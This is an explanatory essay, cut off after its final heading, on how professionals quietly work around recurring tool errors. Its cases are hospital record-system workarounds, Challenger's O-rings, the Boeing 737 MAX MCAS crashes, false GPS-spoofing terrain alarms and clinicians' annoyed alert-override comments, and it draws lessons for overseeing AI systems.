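# How professionals work around recurring AI errors, and what oversight can learn from it

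## What workaround knowledge is and why it stays informal

Workaround knowledge is what the users of a tool know about when it goes wrong and how to compensate. People who work with the same software every day learn a good deal of it, but they seldom pass it on to anyone who could fix the software. *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage* (Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues, 2017) describes an ordinary case at a large university hospital in the Netherlands. The hospital's record system has predefined order sets, which let staff request a group of tests and treatments together. Some of these sets contain mistakes that the staff know about and correct by hand each time they use one.

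An AI model may repeat the same mistake across thousands of users. The people who notice often correct its output at work, and its developers never hear about it. Anyone who tests or supervises the system would want to know what those users have learned. However, much of the close observation of workarounds predates today's AI and comes from hospitals with conventional software or from work that involves little software. It is evidence about how people treat a recurring defect, and only indirectly about AI.

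A systematic error, unlike a random one, recurs under recognisable conditions. A workaround is an informal change in how people work that gets them past a defect without removing it. Blijleven and colleagues define the term more broadly, as "informal temporary practices for handling exceptions to normal workflow", though the temporary ones can last. *Managerial workarounds in three European DRG systems* (Sheaff, Morando and colleagues, 2020) notes that a workaround that does the job better than the official process may gradually become normal practice. A tool's error boundary separates the inputs it handles correctly from those it gets wrong. Workaround knowledge is a rough sense of where that boundary lies, plus some idea of what to do on the wrong side of it. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that its holders show it in practice but have not written it down and may find it hard to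 state.

Users can learn to anticipate only systematic errors. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 100. If the errors fall at random, those checks will catch about five, whichever outputs the user picks. But if all 50 errors fall among 100 outputs of one recognisable type, such as orders for small children, a user who has learned this can check those 100, catch every error and skip the other 900. Experience with random errors teaches users how often a tool fails, which helps them decide how much to check, but it doesn't show them which outputs to check.

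The error has to be recognisable to the user. If it depends on a software setting that nobody at the bedside can see, it will seem random to a nurse even though an engineer can see that it is systematic. Users also need to find out reasonably soon that an output was wrong. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* (Jabin, 2026) gives the example of laboratory results that reach one of several linked systems late while the screen goes on showing older or partial data. Care continues as usual, and the discrepancy may be noticed only when the patient gets worse. Clinicians have little chance of learning the pattern of such a fault, however regular it is. Researchers have since run experiments on how well people find error boundaries by themselves.

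### How it spreads

Blijleven and colleagues observed and interviewed 31 physicians, 13 nurses and 3 clerks in paediatrics, gynaecology and internal medicine, all of whom had used the hospital's record system since it was introduced in 2015. They recorded about 200 hours of video and audio. One of the reasons they identified for workarounds was "social norms", which mostly means copying a colleague.

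In their main example, physicians at the hospital generated lists of patients with the same condition but could not add a remark beside each name, so they had to open the entries one by one. One physician heard from a colleague that the neonatology group had found a way to add remarks. At that group's request, the vendor had added a free-text field labeled "NICU note" (for neonatal intensive care unit) to the property menu of each patient entry. The physician found the field and told colleagues outside neonatology, who quickly began using it for their own lists. This annoyed the neonatologists, who felt that other departments were abusing their field and polluting their records.

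The trick spread by word of mouth among people who shared a frustration. The neonatologists' reasons for having the field either were not passed on with it or did not count for much. Blijleven and colleagues could not decide whether copying such a workaround helped or harmed patients, but judged that it made work less efficient overall. Physicians and nurses at the hospital had another, more clearly dangerous habit of putting important facts about a patient in the field for discharge criteria, because that field appears as soon as anyone opens the record. When the patient came back and another clinician entered the actual discharge criteria, the facts disappeared.

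Not every workaround points to a defect in the tool. One physician retyped patient data into letters because she did not know that the software could import it automatically. Blijleven and colleagues identified 15 reasons for workarounds and attributed five to the users, four to the technology, four to the organisation and two to the nature of the task. A hospital that collected all its workarounds would therefore need someone to identify the ones that came from misunderstandings.

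### Why it goes unreported

Workers readily share this knowledge with colleagues but rarely pass it on to managers. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) followed 26 nurses for 239 hours at nine hospitals, nearly all chosen for their reputation for good nursing, and interviewed twelve nurses afterwards. They counted 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or needlessly. The other 166 were what they call problems, where something the nurse needed was missing or broken, or something was in the way. For example, a nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit.

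In 93 per cent of the problems, the nurse got whatever was missing and carried on with the patient, without mentioning the problem or looking into its cause. Tucker and Edmondson counted any act that drew attention to the situation as a better response, but only 7 per cent of responses qualified. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift coping with failures that the hospital could have removed. The 7 per cent could be a little low, because an observer on the ward might miss a complaint that a nurse made at a meeting the following week, but the interviews also suggest that such responses were rare.

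Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002), a profile of Tucker's research, describes how security tags kept falling off newborns' ankles and nurses kept searching the nursery for them. Tucker found that the most experienced nurses were especially good at working around such problems but too rarely dealt with the cause. "There's no organizational mechanism to learn from these individual failures," she told the Harvard Gazette.

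Lack of time explains part of this. Nurses had no spare time during their shifts, and nine out of ten whom Tucker and Edmondson watched for a whole shift stayed on afterwards, unpaid, for an average of 45 minutes to finish their work. Tracing a fault to another department would have taken time away from patients. Nurses also had little to gain by it. Seven of nine said they felt gratified when they got round an obstacle on their own, and 70 per cent of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone.

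Asking for help was likely to look like incompetence. In 42 per cent of the problems, the nurses turned to someone they were socially close to rather than to the person best placed to correct the fault. *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, a systematic review of patient safety practices, links widespread under-reporting in medicine to a culture of shaming and blaming, among other causes. A quiet workaround is also safer for the individual because, according to Sheaff and colleagues, it usually brings lighter penalties than open resistance.

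Workaround knowledge also stays informal because a successful workaround prevents harm. The patient gets the right treatment, and nothing has happened that a nurse would think of as an incident. Jabin argues that many faults in health software go unreported because they are ambiguous, recur, or have no immediate consequence, and because reporting systems expect a discrete event with an identifiable error. In practice, staff seem to accept a recurring fault as part of the job, even though its recurrence should make it easier to report.

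A defect can also survive when everyone knows about it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term normalisation of deviance for the way people come to accept a known departure from safe performance because no harm has followed. She studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the designers had not expected hot gas to touch them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that gas had eroded a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, and that nobody entered the damage in the tracking system. When erosion turned up again on a flight in early 1984, the contractor calculated that it could go no deeper than 0.090 inches and cited a laboratory test in which a ring missing 0.095 inches still sealed, and NASA kept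 flying. In April 1985 a ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed. The booster project manager imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row. Challenger's final launch came next, after the problem had been wrongly marked as closed. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she had expected to find misconduct, but the records showed people consistently following their own procedures. Her *System Effects* explains that the warnings came to seem less serious because a clean flight would follow a damaged one, odd incidents looked unlikely to repeat, and frequent damage came to look normal. Senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their analysis, so each review confirmed the one before. She finds the same pattern in the foam strikes that destroyed the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

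### Resilience or concealment

Safety researchers disagree about whether these adjustments are a strength. Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, think that on the whole they are. Under Safety-I, their name for the conventional approach, investigators look for what went wrong and try to remove the cause. Under Safety-II, they study why things usually go right. If a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, it succeeds 9,999 times, and hardly anyone studies the successes. Hollnagel and colleagues attribute them to people adjusting their work to conditions the procedure doesn't cover. On this view, the patient gets the right treatment because someone corrects the faulty order set, and stricter compliance could do harm.

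Workarounds sometimes also contain a better design. Sheaff and colleagues studied payment systems in England, Germany and Italy that pay hospitals a set price for each type of case, which gives them a reason to treat more cases. Managers in all three countries found much the same remedy. They agreed on lower payments for cases above a certain number. Sheaff and colleagues call this constructive deviance. It did what the payers needed and the official system had failed to do, though the hospitals were probably less pleased with it.

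In *Why digital health fails silently*, Jabin (2026) argues that the same behaviour hides weaknesses in the system. Clinicians make up for a badly designed or badly configured system, so it appears to work, and managers take the lack of incidents as proof that it does. Over time, people stop seeing the extra steps as a sign of trouble, and when a patient is harmed, attention goes to whoever acted last. Jabin describes a cycle in which an organisation that is poor at detecting and correcting faults drives its staff to further workarounds, which hide the faults more deeply. Both papers are conceptual and present no new data, and Jabin allows that some failures, such as selecting the wrong patient, can be obvious at once.

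Tucker and Edmondson had reached a similar conclusion from observing hospital nurses. In their account, every successful workaround removes the obstacle for now and leaves the nurse satisfied, but it also takes time the nurse might have spent pursuing the cause. The work looks stable while the nurses become increasingly exhausted. Tucker and Edmondson drew this causal model from their observations and did not test it separately.

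In *Safety-III*, the engineer Nancy Leveson (2026) argues that a run without losses changes people's perception of the risk but not the risk itself, and that the resulting overconfidence may even increase the risk. Success shows only that a practice was safe under the conditions people have met so far. The O-rings are one example. The scoping review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* records a smaller one, in which nurses using barcode systems scanned the wristbands and medicines of several patients before handing out any drugs. The computer accepts the scans and on most days nothing will go wrong, but the scans no longer check who receives which drug at the bedside.

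The two readings are compatible up to a point, since one workaround can protect today's patient and also hide the defect from the vendor. Hollnagel and colleagues want to combine the old approach with the new. The readings differ on what a manager can conclude when few problems are reported, and evidence could settle that for a particular workaround. If the staff's corrections to the faulty order set make the system resilient, patients should get the right orders at about the same rate whoever is on duty, including newcomers and temporary staff, and should continue to do so after a software update. If the corrections mainly conceal a weakness, wrong orders should slip through when the people who know about the mistake are away. The mistake should also stay in the system longer than comparable ones that nobody can work around, because somebody has to complain about those.

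To find out, a hospital would have to count every use of the order set, including those where nothing went wrong, which an incident report would not capture. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers compared the temperatures of the shuttle flights that had come back with damaged O-rings and saw no pattern. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later added the undamaged flights. Damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer and on all four at 63°F or colder. Including the undamaged flights would have shown the managers that they should not launch in colder weather than ever before, so Hollnagel and colleagues are right that successes carry information.

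Neither hospital field study has such a count. Tucker and Edmondson measured minutes lost, not harm to patients. Blijleven and colleagues used their recordings and interviews to judge how each workaround affected safety. They asked other experts about the unclear cases but still left some undecided. One part of the test, asking whoever maintains the order set whether they have heard about the mistake, takes almost no effort.

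## Pilots and faulty automation: the Boeing 737 MAX and false terrain warnings

The flight-control function behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the cockpit terrain warnings that GPS interference now triggers falsely both follow rules written by engineers, so they are not AI in the modern sense of systems trained on data. But their errors are systematic, because the same bad input produces much the same error each time. Investigators have also established almost second by second how pilots responded to the errors on the MAX.

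### MCAS and the switches that stop it

An airliner's horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, tilts to hold the nose at the right height without constant effort from the pilots. Adjusting it is called trimming. On a 737, the pilots trim with electric switches on the control wheel or by hand with a larger wheel beside their seats. Two cut-out switches behind the thrust levers remove power from the trim motor, which stops any automatic trimming but also disables the pilots' electric switches, leaving them only the hand wheel.

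Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle is too steep, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate for the change in handling. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS trimmed the nose down whenever the angle of attack rose too high.

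Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, investigated the first crash, and its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) explains how this could go wrong. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that vane read too high, MCAS moved the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds later, MCAS started again. Two full activations without correction could move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit. Pulling back on the control column normally stops nose-down trim on a 737, but Boeing had disabled that safeguard while MCAS was active. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training.

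### The flight from Denpasar

The trouble with Lion Air's aircraft began on 26 October 2018, when the speed and altitude readings disappeared from the captain's display on a flight from Tianjin to Manado. Over the next two days engineers ran self-tests, reset circuit breakers and erased fault messages. Each time the system eventually passed its test, but the fault came back. After the accident, investigators found a break in the wiring of the left angle-of-attack sensor that appeared only at lower temperatures. The readings had been normal on two short, low flights to and from Lombok. The error was systematic, but the engineers had no reason to look for a link to temperature.

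On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the sensor. A repair shop in Florida had most likely miscalibrated the spare, which read about 21 degrees too high. Boeing and American investigators later fitted a deliberately misaligned sensor to another aircraft, and the standard installation test caught it. The Denpasar engineer reported that the test was satisfactory but had not written down the values. The photographs of the test unit that the engineer gave investigators came from a different aircraft.

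The aircraft left for Jakarta that night with 182 passengers. As it lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, which is how a 737 warns of a stall, and it kept shaking throughout the flight of about 96 minutes. The engineer had briefed the captain about the new sensor. The captain handed control to the first officer, compared the displays with the standby instrument and concluded that his own display was wrong. As he reached for the checklists, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The first officer found the column too heavy to hold. Whenever he trimmed the nose up and released the switch, the stabiliser trimmed it down again a few seconds later.

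The captain took this for a runaway stabiliser, a fault with its own checklist, and moved the cut-out switches, which stopped the trimming. A few minutes later he restored the power, the nose-down trim returned almost at once, and he cut it off again. This was in effect a small experiment, and he now knew that the automatic trim was misbehaving and how to stop it, although nothing in his manuals mentioned MCAS. According to KNKT, the crew needed about 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations of MCAS, to work this out.

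They then flew on to Jakarta, trimming by hand. KNKT describes the decision to continue as "highly unusual". Boeing had records of 30 flights with stick-shaker activations between 2001 and 2018, and only five, including this one, continued to their destination. The captain had worked through three checklists, and none told him to land at the nearest suitable airport. The aircraft was controllable and the weather was good. The workaround succeeded well enough to make a serious defect seem tolerable until morning.

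### What the captain wrote down

In Jakarta the captain spoke to the engineer and made three entries in the maintenance log: the two airspeed readings disagreed, the two altitude readings disagreed, and a light had come on for the system that controls how heavy the column feels. The cockpit had displayed all three as messages or lights. He left out the stick shaker, which he believed the other faults had caused. He also did not record that the stabiliser had run away, that the crew had used the cut-out switches, or that they had trimmed by hand for most of the flight. The crew had returned the switches to normal after landing, so the engineer would have found nothing out of place.

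The captain doesn't seem to have been hiding anything. He filed an electronic safety report and sent the same text to the duty management pilot, who was in Saudi Arabia. In it he did mention the trim, writing that the speed trim system, which included MCAS, was "running to the wrong direction", and he suspected the difference in airspeed readings. So the best clue went to the safety department, which acknowledged it at about 8.30 the next morning, two hours after the crash. The duty pilot took the message for an everyday technical problem.

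The nurses Tucker and Edmondson observed mostly told nobody who could fix the fault, whereas this captain told three parts of his company within hours. But he mainly reported symptoms shown on the cockpit displays, and he did not record the action that had worked. That action was probably the most informative thing he knew, because it had isolated the fault to the automatic trim, which none of the warning messages did.

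According to KNKT, the entry led the engineer to follow the fault-finding steps for an altitude disagreement. The engineer flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that passed and released the aircraft at 2.30 a.m. None of the steps for the two disagreement messages involved measuring the angle-of-attack reading, so even completing them all would have missed the bias. A message reading "AOA DISAGREE" would have led the engineer to that measurement. Boeing had meant every MAX to display this message, but because of a software error it worked only for airlines that bought an optional indicator, about 20 per cent of them. Boeing had noticed the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and scheduled a correction for 2020.

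A full log entry might have saved the next flight, even if it had not led engineers to the sensor. An engineer who reads "runaway stabiliser" could reasonably start with the trim motor, but the stick shaker alone should have raised doubts about releasing the aircraft, and the next pilots would have learned which switches to use. In its account of the investigation, FlightGlobal stresses that the next crew had a duty to examine the log and ask about the aircraft's condition, but that log described an instrument problem.

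### Flight 610

A different crew took off from Jakarta at about 6.20 a.m. on 29 October. The cockpit voice recorder captured no discussion of the earlier faults. The stick shaker started at lift-off, as it had the night before, and the first officer spent much of the flight finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. Meanwhile the captain kept the aircraft at around 5,000 feet by trimming the nose up when MCAS trimmed it down. KNKT's timeline lists 21 MCAS activations in a little over five minutes, and the pilots countered all of them.

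The captain then asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much nose-up trim he had been applying. The first officer used the same switches, but too briefly, usually for a second or two, whereas the captain had often held them for six or seven. The nose-down trim built up until the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds of force, well above the 75-pound limit in the certification rules, and the aircraft still descended. It struck the Java Sea about a minute after the handover, killing all 189 people on board.

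KNKT could not determine why the captain said nothing about the trim. He may have been too busy, he may have expected the first officer to notice, or he may not have realised how much he was trimming. If he hadn't realised, his technique was tacit knowledge, because he was working around a defect with his thumb and could not have described what he was doing. The first officer's training records show repeated difficulties with handling the aircraft, so a warning from the captain might not have been enough.

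The two flights come close to a controlled comparison because they were consecutive flights of the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. KNKT lists the incomplete log among nine contributing factors and thinks that knowing about the sensor replacement may have helped the Denpasar crew. However, that crew also had a third pilot watching the instruments, and the pilots differed in skill, so nobody can say how much of the difference in outcome came from what each crew knew.

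Pilots could hardly have gained the missing knowledge from experience, so almost all of it had to come from other people. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s, mostly caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. That is roughly one for every ten million hours, so a pilot who flies 20,000 hours in a career would have about a 1 in 500 chance of ever encountering one.

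### The checklist as an official workaround

On 6 November 2018 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin that directed pilots to the runaway-stabiliser checklist if a false angle-of-attack reading caused unwanted nose-down trim. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) followed the next day with an emergency directive. The official defence was now the response the Denpasar captain had improvised, and the MAX kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

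The FAA estimated the risk of this arrangement in December. It expected as many as 15 fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if the system stayed unchanged, FlightGlobal reported a year later, after a US House committee had released the analysis. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019) puts the fleet at 4,800 aircraft. The estimate depended heavily on the assumption that 99 crews out of 100 would follow the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If one crew in 100 failed, 15 crashes would mean the FAA expected about 1,500 malfunctions.

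The Denpasar crew, who did recover, had taken 220 seconds. They had not seen the directive, and a forewarned crew should be faster. But the FAA was assuming that the directive would make nearly every crew 22 times as fast, which is a lot to expect from written instructions.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Shortly after take-off, its left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees and its right one 15.3. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, believes that something, most likely a bird, struck the left vane and tore it off. That would mean the sensor failed for a different reason from Lion Air's, but the effect on MCAS was the same. According to KNKT's summary of the early Ethiopian findings, the crew carried out the runaway-stabiliser checklist, moved the switches to cut-out and then found that manual trim was not working.

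The cut-out switches stop the stabiliser where it is but do not remove nose-down trim that has already built up. Because they also disable the electric trim, the pilots have to wind the stabiliser back with the hand wheel, and at high speed the air load on a badly trimmed stabiliser can make that wheel too stiff to turn. The Ethiopian pilots appear to have switched the power back on to use the electric trim, which allowed MCAS to push the nose down again. The Denpasar crew had trimmed the nose up repeatedly before they cut the power, and afterwards they could fly with the wheel. Their success in October therefore depended on the state of the trim when they moved the switches, as well as on moving them.

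Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed to the crash. Ethiopia's accident bureau named only MCAS as the probable cause. The NTSB and its French counterpart both published separate comments, which Flightradar24 calls a highly unusual step. The NTSB objected to a finding about missing MCAS documentation, since Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months earlier. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, complained in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that the report had not explored why the crew failed to take meaningful action. These criticisms may be fair, but they don't show that the checklist was adequate, because a crew that had been told about the problem used the prescribed switches and still lost the aircraft.

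A crash so soon after the FAA's analysis was unlikely on the agency's own figures, although one accident cannot refute an estimate of 1 in 100. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the projected rate as one crash every two or three years. At that rate, the chance of a crash within three months of the analysis is about 10 per cent. It should have been even lower that winter, because only a few hundred of the 4,800 aircraft had been delivered. An independent committee later reviewed the FAA's method and recommended changes, although the agency's management declined to discuss the MAX analysis with it.

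### Boeing's assumptions about pilots

Boeing had relied on pilots in much the same way when it designed MCAS. It assumed that any pilot would notice the trim wheel moving unexpectedly and the flight path changing, respond within about three seconds, hold the nose up with the column and then trim away the remaining force. Pilots could also use the cut-out switches but would not need to. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed that pilots would fully correct each one before the next. Boeing also reasoned that the manuals did not need to cover MCAS, because it worked in the background and pilots already knew how to respond if it failed. FAA guidance supported Boeing's assumptions, and KNKT accepts that they were consistent with industry practice.

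According to KNKT, real crews behaved differently. They reacted to the force on the control column rather than to the trim, and they pulled back before they trimmed. Their corrections were often incomplete, so the error accumulated from one MCAS activation to the next. A classic runaway stabiliser, the fault described in the checklist, moves continuously, whereas MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed and started again after a pause. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. Boeing's simulator trials had not reproduced a false sensor reading, and they had moved the stabiliser by only the 0.6 degrees of an earlier design rather than the full 2.5 degrees. KNKT says Boeing was wrong to consider the cut-out optional, and the Denpasar flight supports this, since nothing else that crew tried had stopped the trimming.

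The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and kept it grounded for 20 months. Boeing's redesign shifted the burden from the pilots to the software, which now compares both sensors and keeps MCAS off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can activate only once for each high reading, and it can never apply more trim than a pilot can overcome by pulling on the column.

### False terrain warnings

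Hardly any pilot will ever meet a false angle-of-attack reading, but some now hear false terrain warnings routinely. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of high ground and sounds a "PULL UP" alarm if a collision looks imminent. IATA, the airlines' trade association, says satellite positioning is crucial to the system. Around conflict zones, transmitters now jam the satellite signals or spoof them by broadcasting counterfeit signals that make a receiver calculate a false position. An aircraft cruising high over the sea can then get an urgent warning about a mountain somewhere else.

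The Wall Street Journal (2024) cited analyses in which spoofing affected a few dozen flights a day in February 2024 and more than 1,100 a day in August. Benoit Figuet of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, who tracks such incidents, told ABC 17 News that GPS interference affected about 900 flights a day in 2026. These figures cover all affected flights, whether or not a terrain alarm followed.

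The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, warns in *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) that some crews have responded to false alarms with steep climbs that were not coordinated with air traffic control. Such a climb may take an aircraft through the altitude of other aircraft, and the cockpit gives traffic alerts a lower priority than "PULL UP". A commercial pilot told ABC 17 News anonymously that pilots sometimes have to use the terrain inhibit switch, which silences the alarm.

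OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, suggests a more defensible version of this workaround in its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). Pilots would switch off the look-ahead part of the system at cruise altitude, provided that their airline has an approved procedure for it. Few mountains reach the height at which airliners cruise, so a terrain alarm there is almost certainly false, and pilots can use altitude to judge when to distrust it. But OPSGROUP's *400% increase in GPS spoofing* describes false alerts hours after the spoofing, when the aircraft may be descending towards real hills. A crew that has learned to dismiss the alarm, or has forgotten to switch it back on, then lacks its protection when it is most needed.

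OPSGROUP's workgroup considered this the greatest safety concern that spoofing raises. Its members found the number of false alerts "astounding" and, in language close to Vaughan's, reported an "increasing normalization of risk". RNT Foundation's *70% of Flight Crews* (2024) describes a poll of 2,000 flight crew in which 70 per cent rated their concern about spoofing's effect on safety as very high or extreme. Aviation-safety officials, however, told The Wall Street Journal that spoofing had disrupted some flights without posing major risks. The poll measures only how worried crews are, and an absence of accidents doesn't prove that flights are safe, just as it didn't prove that the O-rings were. Better evidence would be a record of how quickly crews respond to genuine terrain warnings, and whether those who often fly through affected regions have become slower.

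Airlines could collect some of this from their flight recorders. EASA first published its advice in March 2022 and revised it in July 2024, partly because pilots had reacted to false pull-up warnings. In its July 2026 revision, EASA recommends that airlines use flight-data monitoring to find jamming and spoofing events, train crews to recognise both, and assess how losing satellite positioning affects the terrain warning system. It advises crews to check their position by other means and follow the manufacturer's instructions for their aircraft type. It asks manufacturers to supply those instructions and to study what happens when several systems fail together. None of this is mandatory, because EASA does not currently consider the problem an unsafe condition that would justify a binding directive.

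EASA asks airlines to stress to crews the importance of promptly reporting any anomaly to air traffic services, but its specific instructions for jamming and spoofing ask for a report if the event is unexpected, if it may affect safety or if the crew needs help. Those conditions are sensible on a busy radio frequency. But a pilot who has heard the same false alarm in the same place every week no longer finds it unexpected and may well have stopped thinking of it as a safety matter, and so has little reason to report it.

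## Hospital alerts: using clinicians' override comments to find broken rules

Many hospital record systems ask clinicians to type a reason when they dismiss an alert, which pilots don't have to do when they silence a false terrain warning. Researchers in Boston found that the clinicians' comments, some of them rude, could help engineers find faults in the alerts.

The alerts come from rules that people write by hand, not from models trained on data. Each rule lists conditions to check in a patient's record and a message to display if they are met. For example, a rule at Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, covered patients taking digoxin, a heart drug that is more toxic when potassium is low. If such a patient had a potassium level below 3.0, or no potassium test in the past 90 days, the software suggested considering a supplement and repeating the test. When an alert "fires", meaning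 the software displays it, the clinician can follow the advice or override it.

Hospitals keep the override reasons for audit. Clinicians often write them as if someone will read them, but usually nobody does. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital and were surprised that users often knew about them while the developers and safety leaders mostly did not.

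### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override most alerts, and a high override rate could mean that a rule is faulty or that tired clinicians are dismissing good advice. Override rates alone are therefore not enough to identify bad rules. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2 and 96.2 per cent. The share of overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4 to 100 per cent, and for warnings that two drugs interact, from zero to 95 per cent.

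It could also mean that the rule works as written but is of little use. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, studied two hospitals in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia, where physicians overrode 95.2 per cent of 4.4 million alerts. Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overridden alerts against the patients' records. They judged that 246 had followed their rules and that physicians had been right to override 244, so at least 183 alerts followed their rules but were still rightly overridden. The sample is not typical of all the alerts, because it included similar numbers of most types, whereas warnings about duplicate drugs made up 80 per cent of the total. The results also varied by type, and the pharmacists approved of only 43 per cent of the overrides of new drug-allergy alerts, which are among the most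 dangerous to ignore.

### The cranky comments study

At Partners, a student researcher reviewing overrides noticed that some of the comments were angry. *Cranky comments* (Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) then tested whether such comments could identify faulty rules systematically. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules fired at least once, and 120 of them drew at least ten comments each, 36,369 in all. One researcher read up to 50 randomly chosen comments for each of these rules, a total of 4,868, and checked them against patients' charts and the rule's logic. A second researcher reviewed the findings for each rule.

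The researchers called a rule broken if it had fired at least once contrary to its own stated logic. They called it improvable if it worked as stated but failed to account for something important in a patient's chart. They found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with no fault. The 75 faulty rules were 62.5 per cent of those examined and 27 per cent of all the rules in use. Because one misfire was enough to class a rule as broken, these figures don't show how often the rules went wrong. The researchers didn't examine the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments, and some of those were probably faulty too.

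Few hospitals can investigate thousands of comments this way, so Aaron and colleagues tried three methods for deciding which rules to check first. The first ranked rules by the proportion of their alerts that drew a comment. The second ranked them by the share of their comments that contained words, phrases or punctuation from a list suggesting annoyance. The third used a Naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical program that learns from labelled examples which words are typical of each category. A researcher labelled ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and the classifier sorted the rest.

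They compared the methods using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen faulty rule above a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They also counted the faulty rules in the top 20, which they call precision at 20. Since most of the 120 rules were faulty, a random order would put about 12 faulty ones in the top 20.

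| Ranking method | AUC | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of comments | 0.487 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| List of annoyed words | 0.723 | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 0.738 | 9 | 17 | 26 |

The number of comments didn't help identify broken rules, probably because clinicians use the comment box for many other purposes. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes 98 comments on a blood-pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Some clinicians disagreed with the advice, but others wrote that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug or that another doctor should decide, which explains their decision but gives little evidence of whether the rule works. Annoyed comments are more informative, perhaps because clinicians get annoyed when an alert contradicts something they know to be true.

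The classifier was barely better than the word list. Pairing each of the 75 faulty rules with each of the 45 sound ones gives 3,375 pairs, and the classifier put only about 50 more of them in the right order than the word list did. Partners decided the classifier wasn't worth the extra labelling. The comments averaged 25 characters, so staff could read them all.

Both successful methods may look better than they are. The researchers identified faulty rules by following up on comments, so they would have counted a faulty rule as sound if its comments gave no hint of trouble. Aaron and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings predict which rules a reviewer would investigate, and only indirectly predict which rules are faulty. In a stricter test, engineers would inspect every rule without seeing the comments, then check how many of the faults the comments would have revealed.

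### From a complaint to a repair

The digoxin rule shows how a comment can help. One clinician wrote that the alert was misfiring because there was "no potassium on file, but there was a K done!" (K is the chemical symbol for potassium.) Another wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", which is well above the rule's limit of 3.0.

The investigators found that the potassium field sometimes contained text instead of a number. A laboratory might enter "hemolyzed" when blood cells had burst in the sample and spoiled the measurement. The rule mishandled text, so it fired even if the patient had no low result. The clinicians could not have known the cause, but they could see that the warning contradicted the chart. Engineers changed the rule to fire only for a numerical result below 3.0, and alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.

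The original rule also covered patients with no potassium test in the past 90 days, and the repair, as Aaron and colleagues describe it, seems to have removed the reminder for them. If so, some of the 503 alerts that disappeared each week were legitimate, and the drop doesn't show that half the alerts had been false.

Like the Lion Air captain, these clinicians reported a symptom and not its cause. Their comments were more useful than his log entry. Each was linked to a particular alert, and the investigators could open the patient's chart, so the clinicians did not have to guess which details an engineer would need.

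Another Partners rule recommended beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, for patients with coronary artery disease who were not taking one. Clinicians replied "you are stupid" and "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" Carvedilol is a beta blocker, but the drug database listed it as an "alpha/beta blocker", a class the rule did not include. A third rule recommended blood tests for patients taking cyclosporine, even when the drug was in eye drops, which don't require them. The complaints about this were correct, but the number of alerts did not fall significantly after engineers excluded the eye drops, apparently because they had caused only a small share of the alerts.

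### Reading the comments every day

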